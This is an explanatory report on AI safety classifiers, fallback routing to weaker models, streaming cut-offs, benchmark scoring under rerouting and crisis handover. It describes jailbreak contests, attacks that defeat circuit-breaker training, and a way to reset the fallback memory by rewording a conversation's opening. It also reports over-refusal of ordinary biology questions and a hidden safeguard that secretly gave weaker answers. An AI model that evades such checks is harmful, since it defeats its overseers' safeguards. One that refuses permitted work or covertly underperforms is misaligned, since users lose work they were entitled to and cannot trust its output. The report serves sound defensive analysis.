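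A contest also tests a system only against the people who enter. No contestant found a single jailbreak that got the third system in the table to answer all eight questions in detail, but experts outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Attackers also lose some of the model's ability when they get past a filter. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreak methods to ordinary graduate-level science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent with one and 49 per cent with the other. The difference suggests that a better method could keep more of the model's ability.

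### Retuning Fable 5's biology classifier

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. It did this so that it could release Fable 5 for other uses while it refined the classifier. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even "What is protein?" triggered the switch, though Fable 5 later answered the question normally.

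An anonymous test from this period, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gave the model 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic benchmark. The system blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology. It blocked none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. An older Claude model answered all 120. The rates are rough because the test used only the first 15 questions in each subject. Still, the filter blocked high-school biology at least as often as virology, which suggests it was responding to the subject of a question rather than its danger.

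*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found refusals on medical-exam questions and on routine descriptions of inherited metabolic diseases, but could not determine from outside whether the classifier was responsible. The paper contrasts its results with Anthropic's published average of under 5 per cent of sessions, but an average over all users can be low even if nearly every medical student gets refusals.

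Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) announced a new version of the classifier. Staff had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own testing, switches to the less capable model after biology questions fell by about 85 per cent. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the classifier.

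Anthropic did not publish a miss rate from before or after the change. It says only that it checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, meaning research that can serve good or bad ends. The 85 per cent figure does not show how many harmful requests the classifier misses. Suppose 10 of 1,000 blocked requests came from people planning harm, and the new classifier blocks 150 of the 1,000. Those 150 might include all 10 dangerous requests or only 2. Anthropic says that the new classifier draws finer distinctions and that its boundary has moved to let more through. Finer distinctions can reduce false positives without adding misses, but moving the boundary alone cannot reduce misses and may increase them.

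Anthropic's August announcement applied the 85 per cent fall to all switches after biology questions, but *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, applies it only to blocks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The September announcement also reports about 60 per cent fewer interventions by the cybersecurity filter per session of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Part of that fall came from a decision to let the model look for security flaws in software, a rule change that reduces the number of blocks without making the classifier more accurate.

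For cybersecurity, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 does publish a test of how often the classifiers miss harmful examples. They "fully saturate" it, meaning they flag essentially every one. That is good evidence about the kinds of request in the test, but the test can no longer show whether the next version is better or worse, and it gives no miss rate for attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

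### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose an assistant handles one million conversations, of which 1,500 are harmful. The classifier catches 95 per cent of the harmful conversations (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

- Harmful conversations flagged: 0.95 × 1,500 = 1,425
- Harmless conversations flagged: 0.01 × 998,500 = 9,985

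The classifier flags about 11,400 conversations, and one in eight of them is harmful. It misses 75 harmful conversations.

Perfect sensitivity would barely change that proportion, since there would be 1,500 correct flags and still 9,985 mistaken ones. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.05 per cent would leave only about 500 mistaken flags, and nearly three flags in four would be correct. Designers of filters for rare harms therefore put much work into lowering the false-positive rate by tenths and hundredths of a percentage point.

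An operator may accept one correct flag in eight, depending on what the system does after a flag. If each flag ends a conversation, almost 10,000 people lose an answer they should have had. Marking the conversation for later review instead doesn't affect the user, but it gives reviewers more work.

Anthropic uses a check of the second kind. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a short instruction that the system adds after each response, asking Claude to judge how safe the conversation was. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the text. The result goes to monitoring and does not block anything, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*.

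On Fable 5, the method flags 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so a harmful conversation that both miss does not count as a miss.

### Stacked checks and statistical guarantees

Operators often place several checks in a row so that one catches what another misses. If two classifiers each miss 5 per cent of harmful requests and their errors are independent, both miss only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. If they miss exactly the same requests, both miss 5 per cent and the second check adds nothing. In between, when each misses a share p and the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss

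p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p at 5 per cent and ρ at 0.5, the result is about 2.6 per cent, ten times the figure for independent errors.

Two classifiers are likely to miss some of the same attacks, because classifiers trained on the same data tend to have the same blind spots and an attacker looks for wording that gets past every check at once. In a sample of prompts from the 2025 contest, Sharma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 14 per cent of the time against the model alone, 2 per cent with an input classifier added and 0.5 per cent with both classifiers. The output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, which is useful but far from the 95 per cent one might hope for from a second filter.

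Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier on jailbreak attempts were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, although all of them had been trained on the same kind of data. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. The probe reads the model's activations, which seem to provide evidence that the text does not.

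If any one of several checks can block a request, misses become rarer but false positives add up. Two checks that each flag 1 per cent of harmless requests could together flag nearly 2 per cent. In a cascade, where the second check reads only what the first has flagged, false positives become rarer, but a harmful request gets through if either check misses it. If the first check catches 99 per cent of harmful requests and the second catches 95 per cent of those, the cascade catches about 94 per cent. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues set the first check in their cascade to flag very readily.

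Selective classification lets a classifier abstain when its confidence is low, so that a slower check or a person can decide. Given enough labelled examples, an operator can then guarantee, with a chosen degree of confidence, that the error rate on the remaining cases stays below a limit. When harm is rare, this guarantee can be almost worthless unless the limit applies to the harmful cases separately. In the example of a million conversations, a classifier that allows everything is wrong in only 0.15 per cent of cases, so it satisfies a 1 per cent limit on overall errors while missing every harmful conversation.

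Conformal risk control can provide that. The operator collects n examples known to be harmful and finds a threshold at which the classifier misses k of them. The operator can promise an average miss rate of at most α if

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 stands for the next, unseen case. With 999 examples and a target of 1 per cent, the classifier may miss up to nine. With 50 examples, even missing none gives 1/51, or about 2 per cent, so only a threshold that flags everything can guarantee 1 per cent.

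The guarantee holds only if the next harmful request comes from the same mixture as the examples, and people who invent new jailbreaks deliberately violate this condition. The guarantee is also an average, so a classifier could meet it while missing 0.5 per cent of harmful requests in English and 20 per cent in a language that few customers use. It covers only misses, so a poor classifier can meet it by flagging nearly everything. The method therefore suits stable, non-adversarial problems, such as finding customers who mention an overdose, better than it suits weapons or fraud.

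### Checking before display or alongside it

When a classifier flags an answer, some of the text may already be on the user's screen. Suppose a service displays text immediately and its model produces 80 tokens a second. If the output stops 1.5 seconds after the model generates a harmful token, another 120 tokens, or about 90 English words, will have appeared.

Microsoft's asynchronous mode allows 1,000 characters before a stop signal. At four characters per token, that is 250 tokens, or about three seconds of text at the same speed. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails offers the same choice between checking text before release and checking it in parallel. The parallel mode cannot mask personal details, because the text has already been released.

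A service can keep harmful text from users by delaying its output, but they then wait longer for every answer. If the service holds each token for 1.5 seconds, it can stop a harmful output before the user sees it, and the whole answer appears 1.5 seconds later. A service that checks in chunks has to wait for each chunk to fill. With 120-token chunks and a check that takes 0.3 seconds, the first words appear after 1.8 seconds. With 20-token chunks they appear after 0.55 seconds, but an 800-token answer then needs 40 checks instead of seven. Each check also has to include the earlier text, because an attacker could otherwise avoid detection by splitting a forbidden passage across two chunks.

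For most chat, a wait this long is a minor annoyance, and buffering is the better default when the harm is in the text itself. In a spoken conversation, a pause of nearly two seconds before every reply may be too long, and a voice assistant also cannot retract a sentence it has already spoken.

In the 2025 contest, a software error let the system deliver up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had correctly flagged an answer as harmful. One participant's report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic's staff traced it to this error. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the error, so Sharma and colleagues recommend testing the delivery software as well.

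### How early a monitor can tell

Buffering removes the delay of the check, but a classifier still cannot recognise harm until the model has written enough of it. Classifiers trained on complete answers tend to judge better as they see more text, so they stop harmful answers late. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) presents 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers with labels on individual tokens, and uses them to train a monitor that gives a verdict on each new token as the model writes.

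Labelling whole answers causes a different problem. Two answers may begin with the same harmless paragraph on laboratory safety before only one turns to making a toxin. With ordinary training, a classifier learns to score the shared opening at 50 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues changed the training of their probe so that the points where it is most confident of harm count most. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless and raise its score when the answer turns to the toxin.

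A single flag stops everything after it, so a brief spike in the score can end a harmless answer. A classifier that wrongly flags one token in 100,000, independently each time, would still stop about 1 per cent of harmless answers that are 1,000 tokens long. To reduce the effect of brief spikes, the probe was trained using scores averaged over 16 tokens, and in use it works with a running average. At 80 tokens a second, 16 tokens take 0.2 seconds, so the delay is small.

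A monitor can instead estimate how harmful the likely continuations of a partial answer are, as StreamGuard does in *Predict, Don't React* (2026). In the paper's tests, StreamGuard stopped more answers on time and missed fewer harmful ones than a comparable monitor that looks for the point at which harm begins. But prediction can also cut off harmless answers. If 30 per cent of the answers with a certain opening turn harmful, a monitor that stops answers at a predicted risk of 20 per cent cuts off every answer with that opening, including the 70 per cent that would have stayed harmless. That may be acceptable for weapons questions, but in a pharmacy it would block many ordinary answers about overdoses.

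Published success rates often ignore when the output was stopped. In their comparison of probes and classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as blocked if the classifier flags the exchange at any point, and they acknowledge that this may understate the attackers' success. A flag on the last sentence counts as much as one on the first, even if the user has already read all the harmful instructions. An operator who displays text immediately needs to know how many harmful tokens were shown before the stop.

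"Circuit breakers" is also the name of a training method for language models, although the method has no threshold or switch. Zou and colleagues (2024) trained models so that the internal activations that would normally lead to a harmful answer lead to incoherent text instead. Later that year, Schwinn and Geisler showed that attacks on the numerical form of the prompt could defeat the method.

### What an interrupted answer leaves behind

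An application can delete text it has already displayed, but the user may have read it, copied it or taken a screenshot. A program that calls the model through an API may have saved the answer or passed it on. Deletion is worthwhile when the main danger is that someone will see the text by accident, such as a slur on a shared screen, but it does little against a person who set out to get the text. Anthropic charges users for the tokens Claude streamed before a block, since they received them.

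Cutting off an answer can also make the remaining text dangerous. Suppose a pharmacy's AI assistant writes "Take two tablets every six hours" and the filter stops it before "unless you also take warfarin". The customer sees the dose without the warning. For medical advice, the application should replace the whole partial answer with a fixed message, even if every word of it passed the filter.

Tool calls need stricter treatment because a model writes them token by token, like prose, and a fragment may still be a valid command. Suppose the pharmacy's agent is writing a database command to delete patient 4417's prescriptions. If the stop comes before the condition that names the patient, the truncated command deletes everyone's prescriptions.

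Many tools expect structured input and can't read a fragment with a missing bracket, which gives some protection when a filter cuts off a tool call. But some programs add the missing brackets themselves, so a dose of 500 milligrams cut off after the first digit would reach the database as 5. The program should run a tool call only after the model has finished writing it, the model's turn has ended normally, and the call has passed any checks.

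The program can apply this rule only if it checks why the answer ended. When a filter blocks a request to Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's API and the customer has not set up a fallback model, the response has the status code 200, which normally means success. As with Microsoft's filter, the only sign of the block is a field that gives the reason for stopping. A program that checks only the status code will save a partial answer as a complete one. If it also includes the partial answer in the next request, the filter may flag the conversation again.

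Treating every stop as a failure causes a different problem. In the anonymous test of Fable 5, Claude Code reported each block as a hard error. According to the test's write-up, one such error can halt the whole session when an agent has handed work to others. The program that receives the answer therefore has to distinguish at least four endings: a finished answer, a length limit, a filter's stop and a lost connection. It can reasonably retry after a lost connection, but a filter will usually stop the same request again, and a circuit breaker that counts filter hits will record each attempt.

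## Sending a request to another model

Resending a blocked request to the same model will usually get it blocked again, but a different model may be able to answer it. Operators also reroute requests for reasons unrelated to harm. Each reason calls for a different kind of substitute model, so a router that mixes up the reasons can undo a safety check.

### Routing for cost, availability and safety

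A cost router sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant handles 100,000 requests a day, each with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. At the launch price of Claude Fable 5, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, this costs $3,500 a day. If a model at a fifth of the price can handle 70 per cent of the requests, the bill falls to $1,540. The router has to estimate how difficult each request is, but difficulty doesn't reliably show how dangerous a wrong answer would be. "How many of these can I take at once?" is an easy question, but a wrong answer could harm the patient.

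An availability router switches models after a fault, such as a timeout, a server error or a rate limit (a cap on the requests a customer may send in a given period). The best substitute is as similar to the original as possible, so that customers notice no difference. A safety router switches models because of content, so it needs a substitute that is less able than the original to help someone do harm, or that handles the subject with more care.

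Suppose the pharmacy's main supplier screens for requests about poisons and its backup supplier does not. During an outage at the main supplier, all traffic then goes unscreened. A worse problem occurs if the availability router treats a safety block as an ordinary fault, because it then sends the backup supplier exactly the requests that the main supplier blocked. The operator can avoid both problems by checking the content of each request before choosing a supplier and applying the result to whichever model is available.

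According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, only a safety classifier can trigger the fallback to another model. If the requested model is overloaded, has reached its rate limit or returns a server error, the customer's program receives the error and must handle it.

### From a flag to a labelled answer

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, as the fallback. Anthropic said in the launch post that, in early data, the safeguards triggered a fallback in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average.

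In Anthropic's own apps, automatic model switching is on by default. When a classifier flags a request, the system reruns it on an Opus model in the same conversation. The user sees a notice that the model has changed, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that users can turn switching off. With switching off, a flag pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model.

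After a switch, the conversation stays on the fallback model. The user can select Fable again, but if the flagged message is still in the conversation, the classifier may well flag it again. The fallback therefore answers a much larger share of messages than the classifier flags. Suppose a classifier flags 0.5 per cent of messages, independently, in conversations of 40 messages, and nobody switches back. About 18 per cent of conversations will switch at some point, and the fallback will answer nearly 10 per cent of all messages. An average per session, such as Anthropic's 5 per cent, therefore does not show what share of messages the weaker model answers.

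Developers who use the API have to turn the fallback on. Without it, a refused request returns only the successful-looking response described earlier, with `stop_reason` set to `refusal`. A second field usually gives the category of refusal: `cyber`, `bio`, `frontier_llm` (help with developing competing AI models), `reasoning_extraction` (attempts to copy the model's internal reasoning) or `general_harms`. That field can be empty, so a program should check `stop_reason` to detect a refusal.

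A developer can let Anthropic choose the fallback for each category or name up to three models, which the API tries in order. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn that no setting covers a whole account, so every call has to include the fallback instruction. If an application runs several agents, only the agent that received the refusal switches from Fable to the fallback, so one job can contain work by two models.

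The fallback model's input depends on whether the program streams the answer or waits for all of it. If the classifier fires partway through a streamed answer, the text already sent stays in place and the fallback model continues from it. If the program waits for the complete answer, the API leaves out the partial text and the fallback model starts from the beginning. Waiting is safer when the partial text is itself dangerous, because streaming leaves the user with that text and has the weaker fallback model continue from what the stronger model wrote.

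The response includes the name of the model that answered, and a marker in the content shows where the text switches from one model to the next. A fallback is harder to detect in later turns, because the API keeps a record for about an hour that the conversation fell back and may send the next message straight to the fallback model. No classifier declined that message, so the response contains no marker, and the program has to read the usage record, which lists each model that ran.

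The memory saves customers money because they don't pay for an attempt that would predictably fail. But it is a poor security measure. The API identifies a conversation by a hash, a short code computed from its earlier text, so someone who rewords the opening can start again with the stronger model.

The fallback model has its own safety checks and may also refuse. The user then has to edit the message, and a developer's program receives the last model's refusal. The program also receives a refusal if the fallback is overloaded or has reached its rate limit. The design fails closed in this respect, since a flagged request never goes back to the stronger model when the weaker one is short of capacity.

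At launch, Anthropic did not charge for requests that a classifier blocked before any output. By September it was charging for such blocks in biology, frontier-model development and reasoning extraction, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. It chose these categories because it measured few false positives in them, but honest users whose requests are blocked by mistake pay the same rates as attackers. At Fable 5's launch price, 10,000 blocked attempts of 400 tokens each would cost an attacker $40, which is too little to deter them. The same number of attempts with 100,000 tokens of documents in each would cost $10,000.

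### Where each kind of request goes

Anthropic sets the fallback for each model and subject separately. The table combines information from Anthropic's launch post, its developer guide, its help page for Fable, and its help page for the Opus models (*Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*). "Distillation" means training a competing model on Claude's outputs.

| Model chosen | Cybersecurity | Biology | Frontier-model development | Distillation |
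|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at launch | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Weaker answer, without notice | Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5 and 5.1 since then | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model | May fall back in the apps; the API recommends no fallback |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No classifier | Blocked outright |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked outright |

Whether a model can serve as a fallback depends on how capable it is in the subject. Opus 5 answers flagged biology questions for Opus 5.5 and the Fable models, but its own flagged cybersecurity questions go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at the long research projects that could lead to serious biological risk, so it gave Opus 5 biology safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8.

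Anthropic rerouted flagged distillation attempts to Opus 4.8 at launch, but Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 block them. One plausible reason is that the weaker model's reasoning is also worth copying, so rerouting would still give away something almost as valuable. People can still ask these models to explain an answer.

Some organisations can avoid parts of this routing, so where a request goes can depend on who sends it as well as on its content. Anthropic gives organisations it has vetted for work in cybersecurity or the life sciences access to Claude Mythos, which is the same underlying model as Fable with fewer safeguards. A vaccine laboratory whose questions would otherwise go to Opus 5 can apply for this access.

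Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, keeps the same fallbacks, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's early testing recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60 per cent and biology blocks by about 40 per cent. If those two subjects made up nearly all the blocks, these figures imply that cybersecurity accounted for about three-quarters of them on Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones.

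### OpenAI's two routes

OpenAI has used safety routing to send requests both to models meant to behave better and to less capable ones. In September 2025 it announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI said that its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, followed safety guidelines more consistently. Anthropic's substitute model, by contrast, is meant to be less capable.

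This router worked message by message, so one reply could come from the reasoning model and the next from the user's usual one. Many complaints came from people who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model they liked for its warmth. They reported that harmless emotional messages triggered the switch without notice. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked. This is weaker notice than a label because it helps only people who already suspect a switch.

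In February 2026 OpenAI used the other pattern for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and sent requests that its systems flagged as a raised cybersecurity risk to the older GPT-5.2. People doing legitimate security work could apply for trusted access. Programmers soon reported that the system was rerouting ordinary work as well. OpenAI has since released newer models, so both cases are better evidence about the design of routers than about what its products do today.

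The two patterns call for different rules on how long the redirect lasts. If a distressed person moves on to asking about dinner, returning to the usual model does no harm. Someone trying to break into a company's network may spread the work over many innocent-looking messages, which is a reason to keep the whole conversation on the weaker model.

### What routing does to expected harm

Let r be the share of harmful requests that the classifier detects. Let S be the average harm when the strong model answers a harmful request, and F the average harm when the fallback answers it. The expected harm per harmful request is

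(1 − r) × S + r × F.

Suppose S is 100 and F is 20, in arbitrary units. The table compares rerouting with refusing outright, where a detected request does no harm.

| Detection rate r | Expected harm if flagged requests go to the fallback | Expected harm if the system refuses them |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 + 18 = 28 | 10 |
| 95% | 5 + 19 = 24 | 5 |
| 99% | 1 + 19.8 = 20.8 | 1 |
| 100% | 20 | 0 |

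Routing reduces harm only from detected requests, and only to the level of harm the fallback model would cause. Even with a perfect classifier, the expected harm is 20 units. At a detection rate of 95 per cent, the fallback accounts for 19 of the 24 units of expected harm, so a safer fallback would help more than a better classifier.

If the fallback's own checks stop 80 per cent of the harmful requests that reach it, its contribution falls from 19 to 3.8 and the total from 24 to 8.8. The operator has to measure that rate on requests the first classifier has flagged, since the checks may perform quite differently on other traffic.

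Anthropic's case for routing rests on a different comparison. Opus 4.8 was already on sale when Fable 5 came out, so anyone could have put a harmful question to it directly. On this view, the harm that the new release adds is only

(1 − r) × (S − F),

which is 0.05 × 80, or 4, in the example. The comparison is reasonable for deciding whether to release one more model. However, it treats the harm done through the older model as a given. When Anthropic changed Fable's biology fallback from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the relevant F may have risen, and a comparison that always starts from the latest public model would never register such a rise. An operator who wants to know the total harm done through its service needs the first formula.

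Rerouting achieves nothing if S and F are equal, because the first formula then gives the same expected harm at every detection rate. Something close to this happened with Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities, which led to its withdrawal in June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate an attack, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

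Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases and sends the request to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic said could do the same work. So unless Opus 4.8's own checks blocked the request, better detection hardly changed what someone using the technique could obtain. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the discovery was minor, but if its account is right, there was also less reason to add the classifier.

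Rerouting a request helps only if the fallback doesn't share the cause of the harm. The pharmacy's faulty dose table is another case where rerouting fails, because a second model that uses the same table will repeat the error.

Published tests can omit the fallback model's responses. In Anthropic's launch tests on offensive hacking tasks, the classifiers prevented Fable 5 from making any progress. Anthropic ran these tests in a mode that blocks flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, and nobody tried to evade the safeguards. The result is good evidence that the classifiers detect undisguised attacks, but it doesn't show how much help users would get from Opus 4.8 when their flagged requests are passed to it.

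When a classifier flags a harmless request by mistake, rerouting it hurts the user less than refusing it. Suppose an answer to a harmless request is worth 1 from the strong model and 0.9 from the fallback. Refusing the request loses 1, and rerouting it loses 0.1. The operator can therefore flag ten times as many harmless requests for the same total loss, and a classifier that flags more requests will usually miss fewer harmful ones. This let Anthropic launch Fable 5 while sending almost all biology questions to another model. The company estimates that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

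### The hidden limits in Fable 5

In the launch post, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever Opus 4.8 handled a response, and described three new safeguards, for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation. It disclosed a fourth in the system card, the technical document that accompanies a model. This safeguard would identify requests aimed at developing frontier (the most advanced) language models and "limit effectiveness" without notifying the user. The user would get a weaker answer under the stronger model's name, as with an unlabelled switch to a second model, although Anthropic did not present it as a switch.

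Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called the hidden safeguard the damaging part of the release. It argued that the visible filters might frustrate people, but that Anthropic was within its rights to use them and consistent in doing so.

Anthropic at first defended the policy. Its commercial terms restrict the use of Claude to develop competing models, and it told Fortune (2026) that enforcing the restriction through safeguards "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". It reversed its position within two days of the launch. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement to Wired, in which the company said it would make the safeguards visible and added, "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right."

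Anthropic apologised for the secrecy but kept the restriction. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. The developer guide now lists `frontier_llm` as a category and states that harmless machine-learning work can trigger it. Fable's help page describes the category narrowly, with examples such as infrastructure for training a model across many machines and specialised chip design.

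A serious argument for rerouting requests secretly is that a visible block immediately shows an attacker that the classifier has fired, so the attacker can change the wording until the notice disappears. If the system instead returns a plausible but weaker answer, the attacker has to work out whether each answer is as good as it should be. Websites hide a spammer's posts from everyone else without telling the spammer for the same reason. The argument also applies to rivals, who might abandon Claude for a better tool as soon as they saw a notice.

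Secretly sending a request to another model works better when the answers are harder to judge. One of the tasks that Anthropic restricts is writing kernels, the small programs that carry out a chip's basic calculations. A developer can run a kernel and time it, so a well-equipped rival would soon notice poor work. Poor work would be harder to notice in a long research project, where a bad suggestion might take weeks to expose.

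Hidden limits mostly harm honest users. Suppose a university student asks Fable to improve a method for training models, the classifier flags the request by mistake, and the student gets deliberately weak code. The student may conclude that the method doesn't work and might publish that conclusion. A visible block would only have delayed the student by a few minutes. Hidden limits also affect people whose requests the classifier never flags, because they can't rule out interference when they get a disappointing answer.

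Anthropic also loses information when it hides a block. Its help pages ask users to report mistaken blocks so that it can narrow the classifiers, but users can't report a block they don't know about. On balance, the case for notifying users is stronger here, because the rivals with the most resources are also the most likely to detect hidden limits.

When a request falls back through the API, the label goes to the operator's software, so the pharmacy's customers learn of the switch only if the pharmacy's programmers display it. The label was also incomplete at first. According to the launch-day guide by Bricken and colleagues, if a classifier blocked a streaming request before any output, the stream began with the fallback model's answer and contained no marker, though the program could still find the switch in the final usage record. The current version puts a marker at the start of the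 content.

### Whose score is it?

Rerouting also makes a model harder to evaluate. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, in the AI newsletter *The Batch*, describes how independent testers struggled to tell which model they were scoring. Claude Code automatically sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and recorded each switch in a separate log entry instead of in the answer. Testers who did not search the logs would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers. Testers who used the API without turning on the fallback got refusals for flagged requests and had to decide how to score them.

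How a benchmark scores refused questions can change the result greatly. Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With the fallback to Opus 4.8 on, Fable 5 scored 93.18 per cent and ranked second. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.56 per cent and ranked 94th. The 37.6-point difference comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so Opus 4.8 gave about two in five of the correct answers behind the higher score.

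On Vals AI's overall index, the same change in scoring lowered Fable 5's score only from 75.14 to 74.92 per cent, although Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. A broad average can barely change even when a model is almost entirely unavailable for one subject. The index would badly mislead a hospital choosing a model for its laboratory, though probably not a law firm.

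Both scoring methods are valid, but neither measures the ability of Fable 5 alone. The score with the fallback on measures what a customer of the combined service receives, and the score that counts refusals as failures measures the API without a fallback. A tester could score only the questions that Fable 5 answered itself, but the classifier determined which questions those were, so they may be easier or harder than the rest. For a fair comparison, other models would have to be scored on the same questions.

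Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, reports separate pass rates for tasks with and without a switch to another model. Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it completed without a switch, compared with 23.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8 per cent for Opus 4.8. On tasks where the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6 per cent, and the combined rate was 22.0 per cent. Agents' Last Exam also reports that Fable 5 refused about 35 per cent of tasks. If the combined rate is a plain average, only about 15 per cent of the scored tasks involved a switch, so the 35 per cent probably counts something else.

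These pass rates also show roughly how much a mistaken reroute reduces performance on demanding work. On the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone, Opus 4.8 passed about 30 per cent fewer than Fable 5 did. That loss is much larger than the tenth assumed earlier, which suggests that a broad classifier is easier to justify for everyday questions than for long technical projects.

Inspect, a testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lets a tester name fallback models to receive requests that the first model declines. If the tester names none, or if every fallback also declines, Inspect records a content-filter stop and its category, if there is one. The tester can then report refusals separately from wrong answers.

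Ordinary users face a smaller version of the same problem, because choosing Fable 5.2 from the menu does not establish which model wrote a given answer, as Le Goff points out in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %*. He cites an independent test in which a request for a plan to make an application more secure, a defensive task, went to Opus 4.8. Anyone comparing models has to check the label on each answer and repeat the comparison after the classifiers change. Anthropic has retuned the classifiers used for Fable 5's June scores, so those scores no longer show how often a user of the current service would reach the stronger model.

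## Passing a case to a person

Operators can send a question to a second model, but they need people to visit a customer who has swallowed too many tablets, decide whether to call the police, or take responsibility for a payment. The table compares the three main kinds of handover.

| | User in crisis | Suspected threat to others | Agent's action held for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system passes on | A helpline number to the user, or an alert about the user | The flagged account and its conversations | A proposed command, payment or plan |
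| Who receives it | A helpline, a friend or relative, or a moderator | The company's reviewers, who may tell the police | The user or a member of staff |
| How fast it has to be | Minutes | Before an attack whose date reviewers rarely know | Before the action runs |
| What the system does meanwhile | Keeps the conversation open and shows sources of help | Leaves the account open or suspends it | Waits, or works on something else |

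### A user in crisis

The simplest crisis handover involves no staff. A classifier detects talk of suicide, the app shows a helpline number within seconds, and the user decides whether to call. The operator usually doesn't find out whether the user called.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that alerts someone the user knows. An adult user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the case. If they also see signs of serious danger, the contact receives a short message by email, by text or in the app, with the general reason and a request to check in. The message includes no part of the conversation.

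OpenAI aims to complete these reviews in under an hour. That is fast for a human review but too slow for someone who has already taken an overdose, so ChatGPT also encourages users to contact hotlines or emergency services. The short message protects the user's privacy, but the contact has to guess how urgent the situation is. The feature only helps people who have someone to nominate and set it up beforehand.

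California law requires only the simplest kind of handover. *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a notice referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. No employee has to read or join the conversation. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law exempts bots used only for customer service, so it probably doesn't cover the pharmacy's assistant, although a customer may well tell that assistant about an overdose.

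Operators must publish details of the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referral notices they issued. The count will be hard to interpret because it could rise if more users are in crisis or if the operator lowers its classifier's threshold. It also leaves out everyone the classifier missed.

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China proposed a stricter duty in its draft rules for human-like AI services, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)*. According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, the draft required providers to escalate cases of suicide or self-harm to human operators and to contact guardians or emergency contacts.

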